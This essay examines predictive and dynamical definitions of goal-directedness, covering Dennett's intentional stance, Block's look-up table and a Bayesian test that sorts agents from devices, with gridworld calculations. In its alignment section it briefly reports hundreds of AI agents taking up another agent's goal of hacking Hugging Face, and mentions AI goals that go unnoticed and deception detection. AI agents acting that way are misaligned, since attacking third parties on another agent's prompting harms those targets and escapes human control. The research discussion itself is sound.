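# Goal-directedness as a matter of prediction and as a matter of dynamics

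## Two ways to say that a system has a goal

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving in pursuit of some outcome. People readily attribute it to one another and to animals, less readily to plants and machines, and hardly ever to stones, but philosophers and scientists still disagree about what the attribution means. Two simple systems show the difficulty. A ball released on the side of a valley rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough, and the room stays near 20 degrees all winter. Does the ball have the goal of reaching the bottom, and does the thermostat have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees? Intuition is a poor guide here. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for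 Detecting Agency*, observe that some theories would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and that most people would still resist that conclusion.

Under a predictive definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one lets some observer predict or explain its behaviour well. The ball does badly by this standard. Assuming that it wants to reach the bottom doesn't predict how fast it rolls or how far it overshoots, whereas Newton's laws predict both without referring to wants. The thermostat is a borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that an observer can describe it as following a rule (heat when the temperature is below the setting) or as having a goal (keep the temperature near the setting), and that the two descriptions are about equally simple. The paper takes the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett,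 who uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The other kind of answer is based on dynamics, or how a system's states change over time. On a dynamical definition, a system has a goal if its own dynamics bring it to a certain set of states and return it there after disturbances, regardless of who is observing it. The ball is a much better candidate under this definition, because it rolls back down when pushed part of the way up the slope. The thermostat also qualifies if we count the heater and the room as parts of the system, because the room's temperature recovers after a window is opened for a minute.

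### The terms each answer needs

In a predictive definition, the thing predicted is usually a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its action given what it has observed. The thermostat's policy takes a temperature reading and returns "on" or "off". A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for what the system supposedly prefers. If we suppose that the thermostat has the goal of a room at 20 degrees, we suppose that its policy does about as well as any policy could, as measured by a utility function that falls as the room's temperature moves away from 20 degrees. Alternatively, we can suppose that the system is a device, meaning that a rule from inputs to outputs describes it directly, without a goal.

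An observer needs two more quantities to weigh these suppositions. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. The prior is the probability the observer gave the hypothesis before seeing any behaviour. Suppose a mouse comes to three junctions in a maze and turns towards a piece of cheese each time. Assume that each such turn has probability 0.9 if the mouse is after the cheese, which allows for mistakes, and 0.5 if it turns at random. The likelihoods are then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Bayes's rule multiplies each likelihood by its prior and rescales the results to add up to one. After seeing the same three turns, an observer who started at even odds gives a probability of about 0.85 that the mouse is after the cheese, while one who started at one chance in ten gives about 0.39.

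The dynamical vocabulary is older and comes from mathematics. The configuration space is the set of all states a system is assumed to be able to occupy. The ball's state has to include velocity as well as position, since position alone does not determine where the ball goes next. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from all nearby states and then stays in. The ball's attractor is lying still at the bottom. Without friction, the ball would swing from side to side for ever, and the bottom would not be an attractor. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in the attractor. For the ball, this includes every position below the rim, as long as the ball is not already moving fast enough to escape. A perturbation is a disturbance, such as a kick, that moves a running system to another state. After a light kick the ball comes to rest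 where it lay before, but a hard enough kick puts it in the next valley. A ball on a level table, by contrast, has no tendency to return and stops somewhere else when pushed.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a paper on self-maintaining patterns in a computer simulation, reports a dynamical definition that Heylighen proposed in 2023, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin of attraction. The target set is the set of states that such a definition counts as the goal. For the heated room, it is a narrow band around 20 degrees, because the temperature fluctuates as the heater switches on and off.

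### The triviality problem

Any definition has to cope with a small piece of mathematics that threatens to make everything goal-directed: whatever a system does, some utility function makes that behaviour the best possible. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the general recipe. Take any policy. Write *h* for the history of everything observed and done so far and *a* for the next action, and set

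U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximizes U perfectly. We can conclude this without knowing anything about what the policy was for.

Three actions are enough to show this. Suppose a system starts at position 0 on a line, can move one place left (L) or right (R) at each step, and moves L, R, R. Rewarding exactly the actions taken means giving one point for each step that matches that sequence.

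| Sequence | Utility (matches with L, R, R) | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| L, R, R | 3 | +1 |
| L, R, L | 2 | −1 |
| L, L, R | 2 | −1 |
| R, R, R | 2 | +3 |
| L, L, L | 1 | −3 |
| R, R, L | 1 | +1 |
| R, L, R | 1 | +1 |
| R, L, L | 0 | −1 |

Only the observed sequence gets the highest utility. But if the system had moved R, L, L, the same recipe would have produced another utility function that ranked R, L, L highest. Saying that the system maximizes a utility function therefore excludes none of the eight possible sequences. Shah applies the point to a robot that constantly twitches, and to an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. They also recall an even simpler trick from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work on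 inferring goals from behaviour, which is to set the reward to zero for everything, so that every behaviour maximizes it.

The two tricks fail for different reasons. The zero function fits all behaviours equally, so it favours none of them. The matching function picks out exactly one behaviour, but writing it down requires already having the complete list of actions, which the function only restates in another notation.

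A utility function that depends only on the final position, and is highest at +1, predicts the observed moves less precisely than one that maximizes matches, since three of the eight sequences end at +1. But it also has implications for cases that nobody has observed yet. If the system starts at −2 and its goal is to finish at +1, it has to move R, R, R. If its goal is to maximize matches, it moves L, R, R as before and finishes at −1. One perturbation is enough to distinguish the two goals, which is a large part of why perturbations matter so much in dynamical definitions.

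Still, observation alone never removes the problem. Shah's recipe covers whole histories, so a sceptic can always extend the matching function to the new starting point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) identifies the same problem: any behaviour trivially maximises expected utility if the utility function applies to trajectories or histories of actions. An observer therefore has to restrict which utility functions count or penalise some of them. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness relative to a stated class of utility functions, for example all those that depend only on the cheese. An observer can also allow every utility function but give longer ones a lower prior, so that a function as long as the behaviour it describes starts out much less probable than a short one.

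Dynamical definitions also have a triviality problem. If the target set is the whole configuration space, every system reaches its target at once and never leaves it. The target therefore has to be small compared with the basin, and the definition has to specify how small and in which variables.

### Relative to a frame and still objective

Whether a definition is based on prediction or on dynamics is a separate question from whether its result depends on the observer. The two kinds of definition therefore should not be equated with subjective and objective, even though prediction is something observers do and dynamics are out in the world.

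The two observers of the mouse reached 0.85 and 0.39 because they began with different priors, and in that sense the verdict depends on who is judging. Orseau and colleagues call the question of whether a system is an agent or a device "observer-relative". But anyone who uses the same prior and likelihoods will calculate the same number. A predictive definition that fixes the prior and the class of utility functions leaves nothing to the judgment of the person applying it.

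A dynamical verdict can also depend on an observer's choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary. If an observer draws it around the thermostat alone, nothing inside it tends to return to 20 degrees, because the attractor belongs to the thermostat, heater and room together. Two observers who draw the boundary differently can therefore agree on every recorded temperature and still disagree on whether the system has a goal.

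The choices of boundary, variables and prior together can be called a frame. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that this would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

A statement can be relative to a frame of reference and still be objective, as velocity shows. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and someone standing in a field can confirm either of them, although there is no further fact about how fast the passenger is "really" going. Such statements would fail to be objective only if two people who used the same frame and saw the same facts could disagree without either being wrong.

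The comparison is limited, however, because physics has a rule for converting a velocity in one frame into a velocity in another, and Abel and colleagues give no such rule for agency. They leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. If nothing favours either frame, an engineer gains little from learning that the thermostat objectively has a goal in one and objectively has none in the other.

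Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since any measure indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. But how well a given model fits a given system is a fact that anyone can check. Their objection about which model to choose is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze may be the same in all three cases.

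### Why AI alignment wants a definition

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and its arguments often refer to goals. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the concern is roughly that systems that pursue goals very competently will probably attain them better than people attain theirs, so any mismatch between the two sets of goals is a serious risk. This argument assumes that advanced AI systems will have goals.

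One argument for the presupposition relies on theorems about consistent preferences. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the classical theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (one of them rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Shah raised the triviality problem against this use of the theorems. If the twitching robot also maximizes a utility function, we can't tell whether to fear a superintelligent system just by learning that it maximizes one.

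The argument is sound, but it does not address the separate claim, which Shah also distinguishes, that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. Levine gives some reasons to expect systems that at least look like maximizers. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may eliminate such agents. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, also scores their actions with a numerical reward. But these are claims about which systems people will build and keep, and stating them requires a narrower notion of goal than "maximizes something".

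Proposals for safe systems need that notion just as much. Shah suggests building AI that is not goal-directed, and anyone who claims to have done so has to say what the system lacks. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a key aim of alignment research is to monitor AI systems for goals that might otherwise emerge unnoticed. Levine recounts a real case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not from any human.

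Even with the triviality problem set aside, it is hard to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. Someone who sees only the landing could as easily infer that the drone has an accurate map and a malicious goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that an observer can usually be fairly sure that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions, whereas with a language model both the goals and the beliefs are often in doubt.

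According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify a goal, but under strong assumptions: the observer has full information and can design environments at will, and the agent maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. A safety engineer cannot assume perfect generalization. Levine again uses the example of a thermostat, now with its output wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. Before the rewiring, "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" was an excellent prediction, and the room had an attractor at 20 degrees.

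## Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known predictive definition comes from Daniel Dennett, who developed it over some twenty years. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) begins by asking how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through every component until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. A player who knows the program could instead take the design stance and work through the instructions, assuming that the machine carries them out as designed. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player supposes that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to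 win, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

The stances that are easier to use rest on more assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if the machine works perfectly but its program plays badly.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), sets out the steps of an intentional prediction. The observer first treats the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. By default, the observer ascribes to the system all the true beliefs relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The default desires are basic ones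 such as survival, food and comfort, plus whatever the system believes to be a means to them. To ascribe a false belief or a self-destructive desire, the observer must explain how it arose.

The 1971 paper applies this to a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We expect the mouse to head for the cheese without knowing anything about its training or its nerves. Dennett then imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. Someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of bodily movements, it would take four steps and push its nose into empty air, but anyone who thinks it wants the food expects it to take a fifth step.

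The word "ought" in these rules partly answers the triviality problem. An observer can't explain a twitching robot by ascribing a desire for exactly those twitches, because nothing about the robot's needs or purpose supports such a desire. For animals, Dennett relies on their evident need to survive and on the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. A chess computer gets its purpose from its designers. The rules help much less when a system's needs and purpose are both unknown.

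### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett tests his definition on the lectern in the room where he is speaking. He supposes that the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world, and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett admits that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

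Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

This answer implies that a thermostat would have a goal for the householder but none for an engineer who fully understands it, because the engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict it. Dennett accepted something close to this in his 1971 paper, where he called a thing an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In 1981 he rejected it, arguing that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. Yet success can't be the whole test, because the stance succeeds with the lectern too. The definition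 needs a way to compare the intentional description with its rivals that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for a standard for goal-directedness in the variety of a system's behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. We are unlikely to find a physiological feature that all these episodes share and that behaviour unrelated to food lacks, but the description "It is looking for food" covers them all. The thermostat does poorly by this standard, because a single mechanism already explains every time it closes its switch.

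Dennett agrees that the thermostat is about as degenerate a case as anyone could find, but he denies that there is a point beyond it at which a mere mechanism turns into a system with a goal. He also doubts that the thermostat's goal has much to do with temperature, since the same mechanism, wired to other inputs and outputs, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines adding an eye that recognizes shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs, so its goal becomes more specific and it becomes more reasonable to say that the goal is a warm room.

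### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem of the clever engineer in a more extreme form. He imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth and predict days in advance what figures the stock exchange would print. They would no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. This raises the question of whether we would then have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of less capable observers.

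Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

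In a second example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after they hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that someone is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the driver will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. Dennett observes that such patterns absorb physical perturbations. This brings him close to a dynamical definition, because the car reaches the house despite traffic that would have sent a ball off course.

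A Martian could calculate what would happen under every possible disturbance and find that the car usually arrives. So the Martian could predict the outcome but would still lack a short description that covers all these cases.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, turns this idea into a criterion. He takes it from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness: a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. He then has a computer add different amounts of noise. One way to transmit such a picture is to list all 900 dots, using one bit for each. If the picture has little noise, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits.

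Information theory gives the cost of the exceptions. If a fraction *p* of the 900 dots break the pattern, the best code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to identify them, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Share of dots that break the pattern | Number of exceptions | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

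Stating the rule for the bars takes a few dozen more bits. The description is still shorter than the full list of dots at 25% noise, but at 50% the bars are gone and it saves nothing. Image files also become gradually less compressible as noise increases. Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 KB uncompressed. From the cleanest to the noisiest, they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

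Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Printing the same dots as a string of digits would hide the bars from people without removing them from the data. This definition makes a pattern's existence independent of any observer's abilities, which Dennett's answer to the lectern example did not do.

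Dennett uses the Game of Life to connect simple physics to goals. The game is a simulation on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Some huge configurations of cells can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. An observer can predict such a configuration exactly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or the observer can take the intentional stance, working out White's best move and predicting that the program will play it. This takes far less work but sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. The intentional stance is therefore useful even to an observer who knows all the physics of this world and can see every cell.

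But a compact description isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. Newton's laws describe the rolling ball very compactly. "It stays put" covers everything the lectern does, and adding a belief and a desire only makes that description longer. A compression test for goals therefore has to compare the best description that mentions a goal with the best one that doesn't. Dennett gives no method for counting the bits in "it wants to win", but later formal versions of the stance try to supply one.

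### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones sees bars with a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so Brown's rule is more complicated but makes fewer mistakes. Both can make money by betting on the next dot. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own is easier to use and earns him just as much.

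The example becomes more troubling when the data are a person's actions. Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and each predicts most of what she does. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks that both could predict equally well over the long run, and that no deeper fact would then settle which beliefs and desires she really has.

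The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones predict different things, so no formula converts one interpretation into the other.

He concludes that the choice of pattern is up to the observer, but Jones and Brown can still check each other's rules and count each other's mistakes. They could often agree on whose description is shorter, too. If Jones's rule for the dots fails 33% of the time and Brown's fails 5% of the time, Jones needs about 823 bits for his exceptions and Brown about 258. Brown's full description is therefore shorter as long as his rule takes fewer than 565 bits more to state than Jones's. But Dennett also considers how hard a pattern is to calculate and how dangerous mistakes are, and these depend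 on the observer's aims. Someone who needs to know whether Ella is in danger cannot use the two schemes interchangeably, even if they have predicted her other decisions equally well.

### Are goals useful fictions?

If observers can choose between patterns, goals may seem to be only convenient fictions. Dennett had invited this charge by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that treating the attraction between the Earth and the Moon as acting between two points is useful but strictly false. Fred Dretske, another critic, considered centres of gravity perfectly real.

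Dennett answers that beliefs and desires are real in the way that centres of gravity are. He contrasts these with an object he made up, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless for prediction. He adds that beliefs and desires can be causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws people because of what it leads them to believe, so an ordinary experiment could test whether moving it from New York to Tokyo affects the crowd more than changing its colour does, as it should.

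Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replies with a second set of bars. The computer scatters dots loosely around five centres, then sharpens the picture by repeatedly matching each dot to the majority of its neighbours. Bars appear, although the process never contained a clean set of them. In the same way, a person's behaviour could show a goal that no structure in the brain explicitly represents.

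The reply works for behaviour the observer has already seen. But Dennett notes that the second process more often puts the edge of a bar one dot too early or too late, so someone predicting dots the computer has not yet printed has a reason to ask which process is producing them.

### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that the inner process matters to intelligence even when behaviour is perfect. He imagines a machine that converses by typing. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour. Programmers list every such conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence from the person, using the whole conversation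 so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

No one could build the list, which Block roughly estimates would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes the example and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

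*True Believers* doesn't mention Block, but it suggests a different response. Dennett argues there that a small increase in what a system has to handle tends to multiply its internal complexity. A compact system that copes with a wide range of situations must therefore have some efficient way of representing them, which a giant table lacks. Block anticipates this argument and points out that anyone who requires a system to avoid this explosion in complexity has admitted that its inner workings matter. He is right, but the admission is only a minor problem if the aim is to identify goals in systems that someone could actually build.

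It is also doubtful that the example is about goals. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and a system may need neither to have a goal. The machine's behaviour contains a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, since the description "it answers as Aunt Bertha would" is vastly shorter than the table. The example does show that a perfect record may imply little about new situations, because the machine stops when its table runs out after an hour, whereas Aunt Bertha would keep talking.

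An older objection, which Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, does concern goals. A person who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognize it as ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse, so no single piece of behaviour defines the desire. Dennett avoids this objection because his observer ascribes beliefs and desires together. However, different combinations of beliefs and desires may fit the same actions. The delivery drone, for example, may have either a bad map or a malicious goal.

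Objections about consciousness don't affect Dennett's definition of a goal. He says a system can satisfy it whether or not it is conscious, so it doesn't matter that a chess computer feels nothing. Similarly, Hilary Putnam's imaginary people who feel pain but never show it are a problem for behavioural definitions of pain, not for definitions of goals. Concealment becomes a problem for goals when the hidden state is a desire. Block mentions a machine that doesn't act intelligently because it believes that doing so is against its interests. An observer who judged it by its poor performance would ascribe the wrong goals to it, but might predict it very well until its interests changed.

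## A Bayesian test that sorts agents from devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes's rule to compare descriptions of a system with and without a goal. This gives the probability that the system is an agent, meaning that it pursues a goal, rather than a device. Later researchers have used the test to define what it means for an AI system to have learned the wrong goal.

The calculation uses only behaviour and ignores the inner process that concerned Block, so a system can count as an agent even if it merely reacts to its inputs. One of the paper's examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network turns a board position directly into a move and plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win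 at the game of go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues present the device as a counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and leave the design stance aside. But a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" contains no physics, and Dennett would probably have called it a design-stance description.

### The two mixtures

At each step the system receives an input *x* and returns an output *y*. The paper takes the system's boundary as given, which fixes one part of the frame before the test begins.

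The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, and therefore averages over many. Each device *d* gives the recorded outputs a probability d(y | x), and the observer gives each device a prior weight w(d), with all the weights adding up to one. The resulting average is a mixture:

D(y | x) = Σ w(d) · d(y | x), summed over all devices *d*.

The agent mixture needs one more step, because a goal alone does not say what a system will do. For each utility function *u*, the observer works out which actions are best at every point, counting later utility for somewhat less than immediate utility. The supposed agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, its error rate. The observer doesn't know ε either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If π(y | x, u) is the probability that this gives to the recorded actions,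 the agent mixture is

G(y | x) = Σ w(u) · π(y | x, u), summed over all utility functions *u*.

The paper starts from even odds between the two mixtures, so Bayes's rule reduces to

P(agent | x, y) = G(y | x) / (G(y | x) + D(y | x)).

Both mixtures have exact formulas in the paper's experiments. Suppose an agent takes *T* steps, *k* of which are best for goal *u*. Averaging over the error rate gives 1/(T + 1) divided by the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. Each best step multiplies this by one over the number of best actions available, and each other step multiplies it by one over the number of remaining actions.

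The devices in the experiments choose their actions by context, which is whatever part of the situation the device reacts to. If there are *A* possible actions, and the system has been in a certain context *n* times and taken the actions n₁, n₂, …, n_A times, that context contributes

(A − 1)! · n₁! · n₂! · … · n_A! / (n + A − 1)!

and D is the product of these factors over all contexts. Behind this formula is the assumption that every way of dividing probability among the actions is equally likely in advance.

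### Ten steps to a balloon

The figures in the following example are not in the paper but follow from its formulas. A system on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and it moves ten steps straight up to a red balloon, one of four balloons that are equally likely to be its goal. Assume that up is the only best action for the red balloon at every step, that the path fits no other balloon, and that the context never changes.

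The device mixture gives the path a probability of 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286. An agent that wants the red balloon takes the best action ten times out of ten, which has probability 1/11. Its prior weight is 1/4, so the agent mixture gives 1/44. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

Suppose the observer had considered 100 equally likely goals instead of four. The agent mixture then gives 1/1100, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.21, even though the system's behavior is the same. This observer would need to see 22 steps in a straight line, instead of ten, to reach even odds.

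The result is just as sensitive to assumptions about devices. Orseau and colleagues describe a device as having one set action for each context and occasionally departing from it, although their formula allows any division of probability among the actions. If an observer follows the verbal description, gives each of the four actions an equal chance of being the set one, and averages over the error rate as for agents, the device mixture also gives 1/44, and the probability of "agent" is exactly one half. That seems right for such a dull path, since "it always goes up" explains it as well as "it wants the balloon at the top". The first observer got 0.87 by expecting devices to be more erratic than agents.

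The example also shows how the test handles the two tricks that make every system count as a maximizer. If the utility function is zero everywhere, all four actions are equally good at every step, so the supposed agent picks among them at random. Any particular ten-step path then has a probability of less than one in a million, compared with 1/11 for the red balloon. Shah's matching function, which rewards exactly the actions taken, fits the path as well as the balloon does. But there is one such function for each of the 1,048,576 possible ten-step paths, so an observer who spreads prior weight evenly over them can give hardly any to the one that matches. A goal that covers many situations in a few words can get more prior weight.

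### Paths in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system is a triangle that the experimenter can steer along any path, so there is no independent fact about the triangle's goal, and the runs check the test against intuition.

A device in this world reacts to the kind of cell directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. There are 24 such contexts, and about 10¹⁴ possible tables that assign a fixed action to each one. An agent has one of only four goals, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching a particular balloon and nothing otherwise.

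The paper reports each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 corresponds to odds of ten to one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
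| Long detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circles lasted 25 steps. Guessing at random among four actions would score 34.66 on a path of that length, so the agent mixture did slightly worse than guessing. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a device by about 940 to one.

On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, yet the odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to one, far higher than for the direct path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. A longer path also provides more evidence. The probability of "agent" therefore measures how confident an observer should be that the system has one of the listed goals, and it can be higher for a system that pursues its goal badly.

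The random path shows a different limit. The test gives a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle is a device, even though blind guessing would score 138.63 over its 100 steps, better than either mixture. The observer has assumed that every path comes from one mixture or the other, so the one that predicts the path less badly gets the higher probability. The two likelihoods are needed to see that both mixtures fit poorly, because the final probability only compares them.

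The wall-follower is the most questionable case. The paper grants that an observer may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but argues that this is less tempting once we have the simple rule of turning when a wall is ahead. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the agent mixture. The scores therefore show that the rule predicts the path better than a desire for any balloon does, but not how it would compare with a desire to avoid walls.

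The agents in these experiments also have perfect beliefs. The general theory allows an agent to have a mistaken model of its surroundings and to learn from experience, but in the gridworld the observer works out the best actions from the true map. If a triangle followed a route that was excellent according to a wrong map, it would look like an agent that makes many random errors, or like a device. Dennett's observer would instead ascribe both the desire and the false belief to it.

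### One path, two verdicts

The best evidence that the verdict depends on the observer is a run in which the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one instead. The device mixture scores 64.49 on this path, where lower is better. The ordinary agent mixture, in which a system keeps the same goal throughout, scores 92.14, because half of the journey is a mistake whichever balloon was the goal. These scores favor classifying the triangle as a device by odds of about a trillion to one.

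Orseau and colleagues then let the supposed agent switch goals. At step *t* the observer assumes a probability of 1/(t + 1) that the agent drops its current goal. After each step, the observer updates the weights of the goals by Bayes's rule, shrinks them slightly and shares the remainder equally among all four goals. After 20 steps, a balloon that the triangle has been ignoring still has a weight of at least 1/84, so its weight can recover quickly when the triangle turns round. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches adds at most log(t + 1) to the observer's loss, which is about 4.6 after 100 steps.

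With this change, the agent mixture scores 30.30 on the same path. The odds that the triangle is an agent are now roughly 700 trillion to one.

Both calculations are correct, and they use the same path and device mixture. The observers differ only in what they thought an agent might do. The run is a clear example of the dependence on a formal model that Rajcic and Søgaard object to.

Still, the two observers are not equally well placed. The first was confident but mistaken because the right hypothesis was missing from the list. A third observer who gave equal weight to agents that switch and agents that don't would score at most 31.00, because halving the weight of the better model adds only log 2, or 0.69, to its score. This observer would strongly favor the switching model. So evidence can decide between hypotheses, provided that somebody has thought of both.

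Adding more device hypotheses could change the result again. The paper's devices can't sense their position on the grid. If a device could react to its position, "go to the green balloon" could be written as a table with one direction for each cell. This table would be useless on a first journey, since the observer doesn't know its entries for cells the triangle hasn't visited. After many journeys along the same route, however, it would predict the triangle's moves nearly as well as the goal does, and the goal would predict better only in cells the triangle had never entered.

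### Priors over every possible program

An observer can avoid leaving out the right hypothesis by including all of them. For devices, the paper proposes a version of Ray Solomonoff's mixture, which contains every device that a computer program can describe. A device whose shortest description takes ℓ bits in some chosen programming language gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. If one of these devices describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss over the record exceeds that device's loss by at most ℓ bits. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as the record grows.

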